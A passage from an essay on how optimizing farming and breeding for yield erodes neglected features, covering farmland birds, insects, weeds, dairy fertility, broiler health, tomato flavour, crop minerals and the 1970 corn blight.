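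Countries differ in many ways at once, so Rigal and colleagues also used convergent cross mapping, which looks for traces of a cause in the record of its effect. If high-input farming affects partridges, changes in the partridge population should contain enough information to reconstruct the farming record. The reconstruction should fail if farming has no effect. Where it succeeded, a second method estimated whether farming helped or harmed the species by fitting many small regressions, each to moments when the system was in a similar state.

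| Pressure | Species with a detectable effect | Harmed | Helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-input farming | 50 | 31 | 19 |
| Urban land | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| Forest cover | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Temperature | 55 | 27 | 28 |

High-input farming harmed 31 of the 50 species that it detectably affected. If each of the 50 had an even chance of being harmed or helped, 31 or more would be harmed about 6% of the time, so the count suggests, but does not establish, that harm is more common than benefit. Farmland birds tended to do badly, but so did long-distance migrants, woodland birds and species that eat invertebrates.

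Rigal and colleagues are right to call their result only "quasicausal", because they observed differences in farming intensity between countries rather than assigning them. The farming data cover only 2007 to 2016, but the method normally needs more than 30 points in time. To get enough points, they joined each species' records from different countries end to end, which works only if the species responds in much the same way in Finland as in Spain. High-input farming also changed little over those ten years, and the worst British declines had happened decades earlier.

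The measure of farming is also crude. It combines spending on fertilizer and pesticides, so the study can't show which of them does the harm. Rigal and colleagues describe the input data as very coarse and want European law to require better records. Their study adds to the case against intensive farming mostly because it agrees with other kinds of evidence, such as Rands's work on unsprayed field edges.

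### A meadow divided into plots

Experiments are easier with plants because they stay in place. In 1856 John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert divided an old hay meadow into plots at Rothamsted, an estate north of London. They assigned each plot a different fertilizer, which they applied every year, to find out what would increase the hay crop. The Park Grass experiment is still running, and staff cut the plots twice a year.

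The vegetation soon changed so much that it interested botanists as much as agriculturalists. The unfertilized plots have around 40 plant species. Plots that receive nitrogen have fewer, because nitrogen helps a few tall grasses grow fast and shade out the rest. The most extreme plots have two or three species. They have received large amounts of ammonium sulphate, which also makes soil acid, and no lime to counteract it.

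No one at Rothamsted was trying to get rid of cowslips or clover. The plots lay side by side in a field that had been fairly uniform, so the fertilizer is by far the most likely cause of the differences between them. But Lawes and Gilbert started before anyone had worked out the statistics of field trials, and many of their treatments have only one plot.

Storkey, Macdonald and colleagues (2015), in *Grassland biodiversity bounces back from long-term nitrogen addition*, found that plots that stopped receiving nitrogen in 1989 had since recovered much of their lost diversity, especially the limed ones. Diversity also rose across the whole experiment between 1991 and 2012, as nitrogen from air pollution declined. Only extreme acidity seemed to prevent recovery.

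Storkey and colleagues think that mowing helped the plots recover, because it removes plant material and the nitrogen in it. They note that the wider countryside has not shown a comparable recovery. The plots also have a source of seed that a large fertilized region lacks, because meadow that still has the missing species is a few steps away.

### Weeds that lost and weeds that won

Arable weeds fare worse than meadow plants because farmers are trying to kill them. In *The impact of agricultural intensification and land-use change on the European arable flora*, Storkey, Meyer and colleagues (2012) found that, among 29 European countries, those with higher wheat yields had more arable plants that were rare, threatened or recently extinct.

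In *Using Assembly Theory to Explain Changes in a Weed Flora in Response to Agricultural Intensification* (2010), Storkey, Moss and Cussans looked for the traits that declining weeds share. The most vulnerable weeds tend to be short, flower late and have large seeds. A short plant gets little light under a dense, well-fertilized crop. A late-flowering plant may not ripen its seeds before the harvest. Large seeds help seedlings get started in poor soil, but that advantage shrinks in rich soil. A plant with large seeds also usually makes fewer of them, which leaves fewer to replace the plants that herbicides kill.

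The corncockle, a tall pink flower once common in British cornfields, shows that height alone does not ensure survival. Its seeds are about the size of wheat grains, so farmers who saved their own seed used to sow them with the crop every year. Better seed cleaning ended that, and the plant almost vanished from British fields.

Black-grass, unlike the corncockle, thrived under intensive farming. It germinates mainly in autumn, and autumn sowing helped make it one of the worst weeds in English cereals. Farmers tried to remove both plants, so their fates depended more on how well each plant's life cycle fitted the farming methods in use than on how much farmers disliked them.

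### Are insects declining because of farming or the weather?

If pesticides starve birds, insects should have declined too. Long records of insects are scarce, and the best known comes from amateur entomologists in Krefeld, Germany, who caught flying insects in tent-like traps and weighed them. *More Than 75 Percent Decline over 27 Years in Total Flying Insect Biomass in Protected Areas* (Hallmann, Sorg and colleagues, 2017) reports that the weight of the catch from 63 nature reserves fell by 76% between 1989 and 2016.

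In their analysis, changes in weather and habitat did not explain the fall. They suggested that farming around the reserves might be responsible, but they had no direct measure of pesticide use. The entomologists had also trapped at most of the sites in only one year, so the trend depends heavily on comparing different places at different times.

In *Weather explains the decline and rise of insect biomass over 34 years* (2024), Müller, Hothorn and colleagues reanalysed the catches. They included unusual weather earlier in the insects' lives, as well as the weather on the days when the traps were open. Their model accounted for the decline with weather alone, and also for larger catches in recent years.

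That result weakens the Krefeld data as evidence against farming, but it doesn't rule farming out as a cause. Weather and farm practice both changed over those decades, so a model that includes only weather can attribute to weather a trend that something else helped to cause.

Comparing places with similar weather avoids part of this problem. Seibold, Gossner and colleagues (2019), in *Arthropod decline in grasslands and forests is associated with landscape-level drivers*, sampled the same German sites repeatedly between 2008 and 2017. The weight of insects and other arthropods in grassland fell by 67%, and by more where there was more arable land nearby. Meadows in the same region share much of their weather, so weather doesn't easily explain that difference. However, ten years is a short time in which to measure a trend in animals whose numbers vary so much.

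Van Klink, Bowler and colleagues (2020) combined 166 long-term surveys in *Meta-analysis reveals declines in terrestrial but increases in freshwater insect abundances* and found that the number of land insects fell by about 9% per decade, while freshwater insects rose by about 11%, possibly because rivers have become cleaner. In Britain, JNCC's *UK Biodiversity Indicators 2026* shows that several measures of birds and butterflies are still declining. Farming very probably contributes to the loss of insects on and around farmland, but nobody yet knows how much of the loss it explains.

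### Species that older farming produced

Many wild farmland species depend on habitat that farming creates or maintains. Corn buntings and cornfield weeds live in open, disturbed ground, and much of Europe would have far less of it if people had not cleared the forest and kept ploughing. The Park Grass meadow would turn to scrub and then to woodland if the mowing stopped.

These species were by-products of farming. Medieval farmers left fields unsown so the soil could recover, and weeds, insects and nesting birds lived there as a result. Fertilizer and herbicide later did the same job more cheaply, so farmers stopped leaving fields fallow and the birds lost their habitat. The hedge in the farm model was lost in the same way after the spray arrived.

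Spain still has a good deal of fallow land, but it lost 1.1 million hectares of it in 15 years, according to Traba and Morales (2019) in *The decline of farmland birds in Spain*. The loss sped up after 2008, when European rules stopped requiring farmers to leave a tenth of their land fallow. The little bustard, a ground-nesting bird of dry cereal country that specializes in fallow fields, declined by half between 2005 and 2016.

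Between 2002 and 2017, changes in the area of fallow accounted for 76% of the variation in the little bustard's index and 64% in the index for Spanish farmland birds in general. If fallow matters, we would expect the closer relationship for a specialist like the little bustard. But two quantities that both fall over 15 years will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Irrigated olive groves and vineyards, which suit few farmland birds, also grew by about 416,000 hectares, and herbicide sales rose. Traba and Morales therefore claim only a potential causal link.

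Woodland birds in Britain have also declined, by 32% since 1970, and Defra gives the decline of traditional management such as coppicing as one of the causes. In coppicing, people cut trees back to the stump every few years and harvest the new shoots as poles. This lets light reach the ground and produces a mixture of open patches and dense young growth. Woodcutters coppiced for the poles, so when demand for poles fell, they coppiced less and the birds lost the dense growth.

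Less farming would not necessarily bring such species back. Rigal and colleagues point out that birds of open country are unlikely to benefit when farmers abandon land and trees grow over it. The little bustard, for example, needs fields that farmers plough and then leave fallow for a year or two.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an omitted feature falls because it uses resources that the target could use. A by-product can also disappear without competing with the target, because the optimizer finds a better method that doesn't produce it. The better an optimizer is at finding new methods, the less we can infer about a by-product's future from its long survival.

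### Species the harvest needed

Some of the lost wildlife was useful to farmers. Insects pollinate crops, predators eat pests, and soil organisms recycle nutrients. These are supporting features, so a farmer who cares only about yield will keep enough of them to maximize the harvest. Burian, Kremen and colleagues (2024), in *Biodiversity–production feedback effects lead to intensification traps in agricultural landscapes*, call it an intensification trap when farming intensifies past that point and both wildlife and production are lower than they would be with less effort.

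In their model, a landscape's production is the area farmed multiplied by the yield. Yield depends on three things, which multiply one another:

- Fertilizer and pesticides raise it, but each extra dose usually adds less than the one before.
- Farming a larger share of the land lowers it, because farmers use the best land first.
- Biodiversity, which Burian and colleagues measure as the number of species, raises it.

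Biodiversity falls as farmers use more chemicals or leave less natural habitat. More fertilizer therefore raises the yield directly but lowers it indirectly by reducing biodiversity, and a trap appears when the indirect loss exceeds the direct gain.

A stripped-down version with a fixed area of land makes the condition clear. Suppose a field yields 5 tonnes per hectare without chemicals, and a full dose would double that if wildlife had no effect. Suppose also that biodiversity falls in step with the dose and is gone at the full dose, and that losing all of it costs the farmer a share *s* of the crop. If *x* is the dose, from 0 to 1, the yield in tonnes is

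5 × (1 + *x*) × (1 − *sx*)

When *s* is 0.2, the yield rises to 8 tonnes at the full dose, so the farmer has no reason to stop sooner. When *s* is 0.5, the yield peaks at about 5.6 tonnes with half the dose and falls to 5 tonnes with the full dose. By then the farmer has bought a lot of fertilizer and pesticide and lost the wildlife without gaining any yield. In this version, the trap appears whenever *s* is more than a third.

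Burian and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial landscapes, drawing the strength and shape of each relationship from published ranges. They tried 10,201 combinations of chemical use and farmed area in each landscape. The most intensive combination led to a trap in 73% of the landscapes.

The landscapes cover the range of possible conditions, but not in the proportions in which they occur, so the result doesn't imply that 73% of the world's farmland is at risk. In scenarios based on the American wheat belt and on rice growing in Southeast Asia, no trap appeared even at the highest intensity. One did appear in a scenario based on African smallholders, who grow many crops, some of which need pollinators. Wheat doesn't need insects to pollinate it. Farmers grow a lot of cereals in the fields where British farmland birds have declined, so the need to protect the harvest probably does little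 to protect those birds' habitats.

A farmer who wants a large harvest may still go past the peak, partly because nobody knows exactly where it is. Finding it would take detailed measurements that few farms could make. Damage to soil and wildlife can also last for years, so a farmer who cuts back may see no quick improvement. And a falling yield can look like a shortage of fertilizer, in which case the farmer adds more and makes the problem worse. In this case, uncertainty about the environment can lead an optimizer further past the peak, though some writers expect such uncertainty to make it cautious.

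Burian and colleagues recommend staying slightly below the expected peak harvest. They found that giving up 5 to 10% of the maximum harvest often brought a much larger gain in biodiversity. In the rice scenario, giving up 5% doubled biodiversity, but optimizing only for harvest would rule out even that reduction.

Small concessions to wildlife can also reduce production. Many of the artificial landscapes had two peaks in production, one with heavy use of chemicals and one with abundant wildlife. Production dipped between them, where farmers had given up some of the benefit of chemicals but had not restored enough habitat for useful species to return in numbers. Burian and colleagues warn that a weak rule, such as the European Union's requirement to keep 3% of a farm out of production in return for subsidies, might leave some farmers in that dip.

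## What happens to crop and livestock traits that breeders ignore?

The traits breeders ignore belong to the same plant or animal as the trait they want. A dairy farmer who chooses a bull because his daughters give a lot of milk also gets whatever fertility they inherit from him. Birds and weeds, by contrast, live around a crop, so a farmer can destroy their habitat without changing the crop.

### Correlated response

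When selection on one trait changes another, geneticists call the second change a correlated response. The standard formula appears in a review of chickens, pigs and cattle by Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*. If breeders select on a trait X and ignore a trait Y, the expected change in Y per generation is

i × h_X × h_Y × r_G × σ_Y

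- i is the intensity of selection, meaning how far the chosen parents exceed the average for X, in standard deviations.
- h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities. Heritability is the share of the variation among animals that comes from genetic differences.
- r_G is the genetic correlation, between −1 and 1. It is negative if genes that raise X tend to lower Y.
- σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y, which measures how much animals differ in it.

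Suppose X is milk yield and Y is a fertility score, with i = 1, h_X = 0.6, h_Y = 0.2, r_G = −0.3 and σ_Y = 20 points. The chosen parents are one standard deviation above average in milk yield. Part of that advantage comes from good feed or luck, so their genetic merit for milk is 0.6 genetic standard deviations above average. Because of the genetic correlation, their merit for fertility is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 genetic standard deviations below average. One genetic standard deviation of fertility is 0.2 × 20 = 4 points, so the next generation scores 0.72 points lower. After ten generations at this rate, the herd would lose 7.2 points of fertility without anyone selecting against it.

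If the breeders selected equally hard for fertility and ignored milk, fertility would rise by only 0.8 points per generation. It responds slowly because its heritability is 0.04, so a cow's own record is a poor guide to her genes. Milk yield has a heritability of 0.36 in this example, so breeders can identify the genes for high yield much more accurately. Selecting for milk therefore unintentionally lowers fertility almost as fast as selecting for fertility would raise it.

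Only r_G can be negative in the formula, so its sign determines the direction of the change. If it were +0.3, fertility would rise by 0.72 points per generation. Real correlations can be positive or negative. In pigs, genes for fast growth tend to produce heavier piglets, which survive better. In dairy cattle, Rauw and colleagues conclude that selection for milk generally raises the risk of mastitis, an infection of the udder, but lowers the risk of ovarian cysts. Genes for fast growth also tend to bring forward puberty in pigs, while genes for lean meat tend to delay it, so the age of puberty depends partly on how strongly breeders select for each trait.

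If r_G is zero, selection on X does not consistently raise or lower Y, so Y only drifts. Drift is random change that occurs because a limited number of parents never carry an exactly average sample of genes. With an effective population of 100 parents in the example above, fertility would typically drift up or down by about 0.4 points in one generation and about 2 points over 25. With an r_G of −0.3, selection would lower fertility by 18 points over the same period.

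Genetic correlations have two causes. In pleiotropy, a single gene affects both traits. In linkage, separate genes lie close together on a chromosome, so animals tend to inherit them together. Linked genes can separate when chromosomes exchange pieces, which gives breeders a chance to keep one and discard the other. Rauw and colleagues warn that estimates of genetic correlations are rarely precise and that they differ between populations, partly because they depend on how common each gene variant is. Selection changes those frequencies, so we can't assume that the loss of 0.72 points will continue unchanged for fifty generations.

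Breeders can sometimes protect an ignored trait with little loss of progress in the trait they select for. If they knew every animal's genetic merit exactly, they could hold fertility constant and still get √(1 − 0.3²), or about 95%, of the original progress in milk, where 0.3 is the strength of the genetic correlation between the two traits. Breeders who give fertility no weight will not give up even that 5% to protect it. The loss grows with the strength of the correlation and with errors in measuring fertility.

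### Milk and fertility in dairy cows

The clearest evidence comes from two lines of Holsteins, the main American dairy breed, at the University of Minnesota. Since 1964 the university has kept one line without selecting it for any trait. It kept the other under the same conditions but selected it for milk. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that milk yield and fertility stayed level in the unselected line. The selected line followed the national trend. U.S. Holsteins gave 79% more milk in 2004 than in 1964 but took about 30 days longer to conceive.

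Because the two lines shared a farm, changes in feed or housing can't be the main reason for the difference between them. Other experiments leave more doubt about how large such a difference is. In one that Rauw and colleagues summarize, high-yielding Holsteins took 217 days after calving to conceive and ordinary ones took 74, but the experiment had only 20 cows. In a study of 1,056 Jerseys, the figures were 110 and 99 days, and a study of 625 Holsteins found no significant difference in the trend. Records from ordinary farms are harder to interpret, because farmers may wait longer before inseminating a cow that is still giving a lot of milk.

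A likely cause is a shortage of energy. In the weeks after calving, a high-yielding cow needs more energy to make milk than she can get from food, so she draws the rest from her own fat. The shortage seems to disturb the hormones that control ovulation. In one study, cows first ovulated about ten days after the shortage peaked.

The relationship between milk yield and fertility also changed as yields rose. Data from before 1970 show little or no association between the two, according to a review that Rauw and colleagues cite, while studies after 1975 more often linked high yield to low fertility. A cow with energy to spare can give more milk without sacrificing anything else. The change fits the earlier suggestion that a neutral feature may start to compete with the target as optimization pressure increases, although later studies may also have been better at detecting the effect.

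Ma and colleagues looked for traces of selection in the cattle's DNA. About 40% of the genetic markers they examined had changed in frequency by at least ten percentage points over 40 years. They identified 234 regions that selection had affected, and 125 of these contained or lay near genes with known roles in fertility. In those 125, the correlation between a marker's effect on milk and its effect on pregnancy was −0.30, compared with −0.21 in the other regions. They infer that harmful variants of fertility genes "hitchhiked", becoming common because they lay close to variants that raised milk yield. However, the correlation across all 234 regions was −0.27, the same as in the whole genome. The DNA evidence therefore supports a general conflict between milk and fertility more strongly than it supports hitchhiking.

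### What happened when fertility entered the target

American breeders rank bulls by Net Merit, an index that adds up many traits' estimated contributions to farm profit. Until 1994 the index concentrated on production. Holstein pregnancy rates fell between 1960 and 2000, according to *Impact on U.S. Dairy*, an overview from the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, which runs the national evaluations. The fall slowed after 1994, when the index began to include how long cows remain productive. Infertile cows leave the herd early, so rewarding long working lives indirectly rewarded fertility.

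Fertility entered the index directly in 2003, when daughter pregnancy rate received 7% of the total emphasis (VanRaden and Seykora, 2003, *Fertility and calving ease in Net Merit*). Daughter pregnancy rate is the share of a bull's non-pregnant daughters that become pregnant in each 21-day cycle. *Genomic selection and reproductive efficiency in dairy cattle* puts its heritability at only about 4%, so progress was slow while breeders had to judge bulls from their daughters' records.

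Genomic selection, which estimates an animal's merit from DNA markers, allowed faster progress from about 2009. Breeders no longer had to wait years for a bull's daughters to grow up, and the average age of the fathers of new bulls fell from about seven years to less than two and a half. *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals in US Holstein dairy cattle* (García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues, 2016) found that genetic improvement accelerated by 50 to 100% for milk, fat and protein yields, and became three to four times as fast for traits with low heritability, including fertility. In 1998, Rauw and colleagues had warned that new DNA techniques would make the side effects of selection appear faster. The same techniques helped fertility because the selection index included it by then.

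A geneticist from the breeding council reports in Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline* that the average number of inseminations Holsteins needed per conception fell from 2.5 in 2010 to 2.0 in 2020. The article credits better housing, feed and reproduction programmes as well as genetic tools. Many farms now use hormones to time ovulation, so staff can inseminate cows without waiting for signs of heat.

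The council has since separated the effects of breeding from those of management. CDCB's *April 2025* (2025), a set of tables on genetic change, compares Holsteins born in 2020 with those born in 2015. Changes are in percentage points.

| Measure | Overall change | From breeding | From environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy rate | +0.72 | −0.42 | +1.14 |
| Conception rate, cows | +3.20 | +0.90 | +2.30 |
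| Conception rate, heifers | +0.75 | +1.88 | −1.13 |

Conception rate is the share of inseminations that succeed, whereas pregnancy rate also depends on how soon after calving a cow is inseminated. Breeding improved conception rate, but Holsteins' genetic merit for pregnancy rate fell slightly. Better management more than made up for that loss. Jerseys also lost genetic merit for pregnancy rate. The overall numbers don't show the genetic decline.

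Pregnancy rate's share of the index has also shrunk, to 4.1% in 2021 (CDCB, *National dairy genetic index update base change set for April 2025*) and to 2.1% in 2025. Milk fat now has 31.8%. In its explanation of the index, the agriculture department expects selection on these weights to lower pregnancy rate by 0.2 points per decade while adding about 137 pounds to a cow's yearly fat yield (USDA, 2025). The index includes pregnancy rate, but gives it too little weight to offset the effect of selecting for the other traits. In a separate index for grazing herds, where cows must calve in time for the spring grass, pregnancy rate has 5.6% of the emphasis and is expected to rise slightly.

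These weights come from estimates of profit. USDA notes that healthier, longer-lived cows may also benefit consumers, but it counts only the direct benefits to the herd's profit. Fertility got into the index because infertile cows cost money. Fertility's recovery is good evidence that optimizers can repair damage to a feature once someone adds it to the target, but a trait that harms cows without reducing profits would not get into the index this way.

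### Fast-growing chickens

Broilers, chickens raised for meat, have changed even more than dairy cows. *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005* (Zuidhof, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) reports on three strains raised on the same feed. At eight weeks, birds from a line unselected since 1957 weighed about 0.9 kg, and the 2005 birds about 4.2 kg.

Rauw and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared a commercial strain from 1991 with an unselected line from 1957. By six weeks of age, 9.7% of the commercial birds and 2.2% of the unselected birds had died. Tibial dyschondroplasia, in which cartilage at the top of the shin bone fails to harden into bone, affected 47.5% of the commercial birds and 1.2% of the unselected ones. The two strains did not descend from the same flock, so some of the difference might be older than the selection for growth,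 but that is unlikely to explain all of a nearly fortyfold gap in dyschondroplasia.

The effects depended on which trait breeders selected for, even when the purpose was the same: producing meat cheaply. In another experiment, 28% of male chickens from a line selected for body weight had severe dyschondroplasia, compared with 3% from a line selected to need less feed per kilogram of growth. Death rates were 7.4% in the body-weight line and 2.0% in the other.

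Selection for growth also changed appetite. Researchers took hens from lines bred for high and low weight and damaged the part of the brain that signals fullness. The low-weight hens became obese, as expected, but the high-weight hens did not, which suggests that selection had already weakened their sense of fullness. When researchers force-fed newly hatched chicks, those from the low-weight line could take 150% more than they ate by choice. Chicks from the high-weight line could take no more, apparently because they were already eating as much as their gut could hold.

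Biologists often explain such side effects by saying that an animal has limited resources, and those it uses for growth or milk can't go to resisting disease or coping with stress. *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield on the welfare of dairy cows* adds that better feed can relieve the conflict until some resource becomes scarce again. This is close to the fixed budget in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but the scarce resource can change. Broilers have plenty of feed, but their hearts and lungs have become smaller relative to their bodies, so they may run short of oxygen instead. Ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen that often accompanies heart failure, used to be a disease of chickens at high altitude, but since about 1980 farmers have also found it in broilers at sea level.

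Technology can make up for the loss of a trait that breeders would otherwise have to keep. Male turkeys became so heavy that they injured hens when mating, which would once have limited how large breeders could make them. But breeders switched entirely to artificial insemination and kept selecting for weight. The ability to mate was a supporting feature that lost its protection, like the hedge in the farm model.

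Breeders have since started selecting for leg health too. *Twenty-five years of selection for improved leg health in purebred broiler lines and underlying genetic parameters* (Kapell, Hill and colleagues, 2012) reports that leg disorders became less common in the breeding company Aviagen's lines while growth continued to improve. Most of the researchers worked for Aviagen, and the birds were breeding stock rather than chickens on ordinary farms. *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) reports that 27.6% of birds on British farms walked poorly at about 40 days old, and 3.3% could hardly walk. As with cows, selecting for the trait probably helped, but farmers can still sell chickens that limp for their last week.

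### Tomato flavour

Growers sell tomatoes by weight, and the fruit must survive transport and look good on a shelf. Flavour is harder to breed for because it depends on sugars, acids and dozens of volatile chemicals, which produce aroma. In *A chemical genetic roadmap to improved tomato flavor*, Tieman, Zhu and colleagues (2017) measured these chemicals in 398 modern, heirloom and wild tomatoes. They asked consumer panels to taste about a hundred varieties and worked out which chemicals predicted how much people liked the fruit. Thirteen of the volatiles associated with flavour were significantly less abundant in modern varieties than in heirlooms.

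Sugar and aroma in tomatoes seem to have declined for different reasons. Larger fruit tended to contain less sugar, and the gene variants that increase sugar became rare as breeders selected for size, so there was a trade-off between the two. The volatile compounds that produce aroma affect flavour in tiny quantities, which take the plant few resources to make. Breeders probably lost many of them because nobody checked for them, either through drift or because a poor variant lay close to a useful gene. Breeders should therefore be able to restore aroma without losing much yield.

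For decades, breeders selected tomatoes for even colour, with no way to know that this also reduced the fruit's sugar. They preferred tomatoes that are an even pale green before ripening because growers can more easily judge when to pick them. *Uniform ripening Encodes a Golden 2-like Transcription Factor* (Powell, Nguyen et al., 2012) traced the even colour to a broken gene. The working version of the gene increases the number of chloroplasts, the structures that capture sunlight, at the top of the unripe fruit. The extra chloroplasts make the top dark green and add sugar to the ripe fruit.

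Later work suggests that the conflict between sugar and size is weaker than it looked. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Releasing a sugar brake generates sweeter tomato without yield penalty*, used gene editing to disable two genes that limit sugar production. Glucose and fructose rose by up to 30%, and the fruit was no smaller. The plants made fewer and lighter seeds, but the seeds still germinated normally. Few people who eat tomatoes would mind having fewer seeds, so breeders may be right to ignore this trait.

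### Do modern crops contain fewer minerals?

A similar claim about nutrients is more controversial. Davis, Epp and Riordan (2004), in *Changes in USDA Food Composition Data for 43 Garden Crops, 1950 to 1999*, compared official American tables of the nutrients in fruit and vegetables. Six of 13 nutrients, including calcium, iron and vitamin C, showed statistically reliable declines, with typical declines ranging from 6% for protein to 38% for riboflavin, a B vitamin. Davis and colleagues thought changes in crop varieties were the easiest explanation, because breeders had selected for yield, which might have lowered nutrient content.

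Marles (2017) argues in *Mineral nutrient composition of vegetables, fruits and grains* that tables published decades apart can't be compared reliably. The samples came from different places and differed in ripeness, and laboratories changed their methods. Natural variation is also large. Copper shows some of the largest apparent declines, but the amount in vegetables naturally varies about fifteenfold. Mayer, Trenchard and Rayns (2022) compared British tables from 1940 and 2019 in *Historical changes in the mineral content of fruit and vegetables in the UK* and reported that iron had fallen by half. Marles's objection applies to this comparison too.

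Archived samples avoid much of this problem because a laboratory can analyse all of them in the same way. Rothamsted, the estate with the Park Grass meadow, has stored wheat from another experiment since the 1840s. *Evidence of decreasing mineral density in wheat grain over the last 160 years* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2008) reports that zinc, iron, copper and magnesium in this wheat stayed roughly level until the mid-1960s and then fell. The fall coincided with the introduction of short-strawed, high-yielding wheat. The soil had not lost these minerals, and their levels in the grain fell even on unfertilized plots. For *Historical shifting in grain mineral density of landmark rice and wheat cultivars* (2023), Debnath, Dey and colleagues grew Indian rice and wheat from different decades together and also found lower levels of zinc and iron in the newer varieties. Because the varieties shared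 soil and weather, the main difference between them was genetic.

Marles accepts this kind of evidence. Both sides agree that high-yielding varieties can dilute minerals by producing more starch without taking up proportionally more minerals. If a new wheat yields 50% more grain but takes up only 20% more iron, each kilogram of grain contains 20% less iron (1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8), although the field's harvest contains 20% more iron in total. Fertilizer and irrigation can have the same effect on an old variety, so dilution doesn't always result from breeding.

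There is good evidence of a genetic decline in wheat and rice, but the evidence is weak for garden vegetables, where the most alarming numbers come from the old tables. Marles thinks higher yields outweigh the dilution, which people can make up for by eating the recommended amounts of vegetables, fruit and whole grains. That is reasonable advice for people who can afford a varied diet, but a family that lives mostly on rice has fewer ways to replace lost zinc.

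### The 1970 corn blight

Farmers benefit from uniform crops because identical plants ripen together and suit the same machines. Breeding targets therefore leave out variety, which is a property of a whole region's crop rather than of any single plant. This lack of variety led to costly crop losses in the United States in 1970.

American farmers grew hybrid corn, which seed companies produced by planting two inbred lines in neighbouring rows and letting one pollinate the other. Corn plants have male flowers in a tassel at the top and female flowers lower down, so a plant can pollinate itself. To prevent this, the companies hired large crews each summer to pull the tassels off every plant in the rows meant to receive pollen.

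In the 1940s, breeders in Texas found corn that produced no working pollen. The cause was in the cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and corn inherits its cytoplasm only from the mother plant. Seed companies bred this Texas cytoplasm into their female lines, so they no longer needed crews to remove the tassels by hand. Their male lines carried genes that restored fertility, so the farmer's crop still made pollen. The hybrids looked different from one another and had different genes in their nuclei, but by 1970 about 85% of American corn had the same cytoplasm.

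Researchers in the Philippines had reported in 1961 that corn with Texas cytoplasm was unusually susceptible to southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease. American trials did not find the same weakness, because the strain of fungus to which this corn is susceptible was not yet common in the United States. Blight had been a minor disease there, and companies continued to use the cytoplasm.

The new strain, race T, damaged some Midwestern fields in 1969. In 1970 it spread north from Florida during a warm, wet season and reached the Corn Belt in summer. *The Impacts of the Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemics of 1970–1971* (Ullstrup, 1972) describes losses of about 15% of the national crop, worth around a billion dollars at the time. Some farms in the South lost nearly their whole crop. The average American yield fell from about 86 bushels per acre in 1969 to 72 in 1970.

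Seed companies went back to ordinary cytoplasm and rehired the detasselling crews. They did not have enough resistant seed for everyone in 1971, but the weather was less favourable to the fungus and yields recovered to 88 bushels an acre. The country had grain reserves, so the epidemic raised prices without causing hunger.

Researchers later found that an unusual gene in the Texas cytoplasm caused both the male sterility and the weakness to the fungus. The gene is in the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Its protein prevents the plant from making pollen and also lets the fungus's toxin punch holes in the mitochondria, so breeders could not have selected against the weakness and kept the sterility. *Mutation to male fertility and toxin insensitivity in Texas (T)-cytoplasm maize* (Wise, Pring and Gengenbach, 1987) describes corn plants that had lost their sensitivity to the toxin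 and regained their pollen. In one of them, a small mutation had disabled this gene.

This is an extreme form of pleiotropy, but the formula for correlated response would not have predicted it. Where race T was absent, plants with Texas cytoplasm were about as healthy as any others, so there was almost no difference in blight damage to correlate with sterility. To measure the correlation, breeders would have had to expose the plants to a strain of fungus that most breeders had never encountered.

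### Has crop diversity fallen?

After the epidemic, the US National Academy of Sciences (1972) examined other crops in *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* and found many of them impressively uniform. The evidence doesn't show, however, that breeding steadily reduces diversity. *Genetic diversity trends in twentieth century crop cultivars* (Van de Wouw, van Hintum and colleagues, 2010) combined 44 studies of eight field crops. Varieties released in the 1960s were about 6% less diverse than those of the 1950s, but diversity then seems to have recovered, and there was no substantial fall over the century as a whole. Breeders need genetic differences to work with, even when farmers ignore diversity, and they have brought in genes from distant varieties and wild relatives to resist new diseases.

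That result covers only varieties from professional breeders, so it leaves out the earlier replacement of landraces, the mixed local populations that farmers had kept for centuries. *Crop genetic erosion* (Khoury, Brush and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies of landraces, modern varieties, wild relatives and seed collections. It reports marked losses in all four, but also cases where diversity held steady or increased, depending on the crop, the region and the method of measurement.

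A list of released varieties also doesn't show what farmers plant. A country with fifty registered wheats has little protection if one of them covers most of its fields. The corn of 1970 would have looked fairly diverse in a study of nuclear DNA, which would have missed the weakness the plants shared in their cytoplasm. General diversity lowers the chance that every plant has the same flaw, but doesn't eliminate it.

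Livestock breeders face a similar problem with inbreeding. Using the best few bulls on thousands of farms makes cows more closely related. CDCB's *2025 Genetic Base Change* (2025) notes that inbreeding among Holsteins increased between the cows born in 2015 and those born in 2020. CDCB adjusts its estimates of each bull's merit for the expected effects of inbreeding on his offspring. This adjustment accounts for the effects of inbreeding in ordinary years, but it doesn't necessarily include the risk of a disease to which most Holsteins are susceptible.

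Forestry shows the same risk over a longer period. From the late eighteenth century, German foresters replaced many mixed woods with even-aged stands of spruce or pine, which grew fast and were easy to measure and harvest. The forester Richard Plochmann estimated in 1968 that repeated crops of pure spruce had lost 20 to 30% of their production on some sites. *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, 2014) reports that spruce on long-term plots was growing faster than it had in 1960, so the decline was not general. The larger losses came suddenly, when bark beetles spread through spruce weakened by the drought that began in 2018. *A First Assessment of Canopy Cover Loss in Germany's Forests after the 2018–2020 Drought Years* (Thonfeld, Gessner and colleagues, 2022) estimates from satellite images that the country lost about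 501,000 hectares of tree cover, nearly 5% of its forest, in little more than three years.

### Features that pay only in bad years

Breeders and farmers may neglect diversity even if they care only about yield, because a single variety can produce more than a mixture in most years but less in the long run. Suppose a single variety produces 10 tonnes per hectare in an ordinary year and 5 in a blight year. A mixture produces 9.9 tonnes in an ordinary year, because some of its varieties are slightly worse, and 9 in a blight year. If blight comes once in twenty years, the mixture produces 197.1 tonnes per hectare over those years and the single variety produces 195. The mixture produces more overall as long as blight comes more often than once in 41 years.

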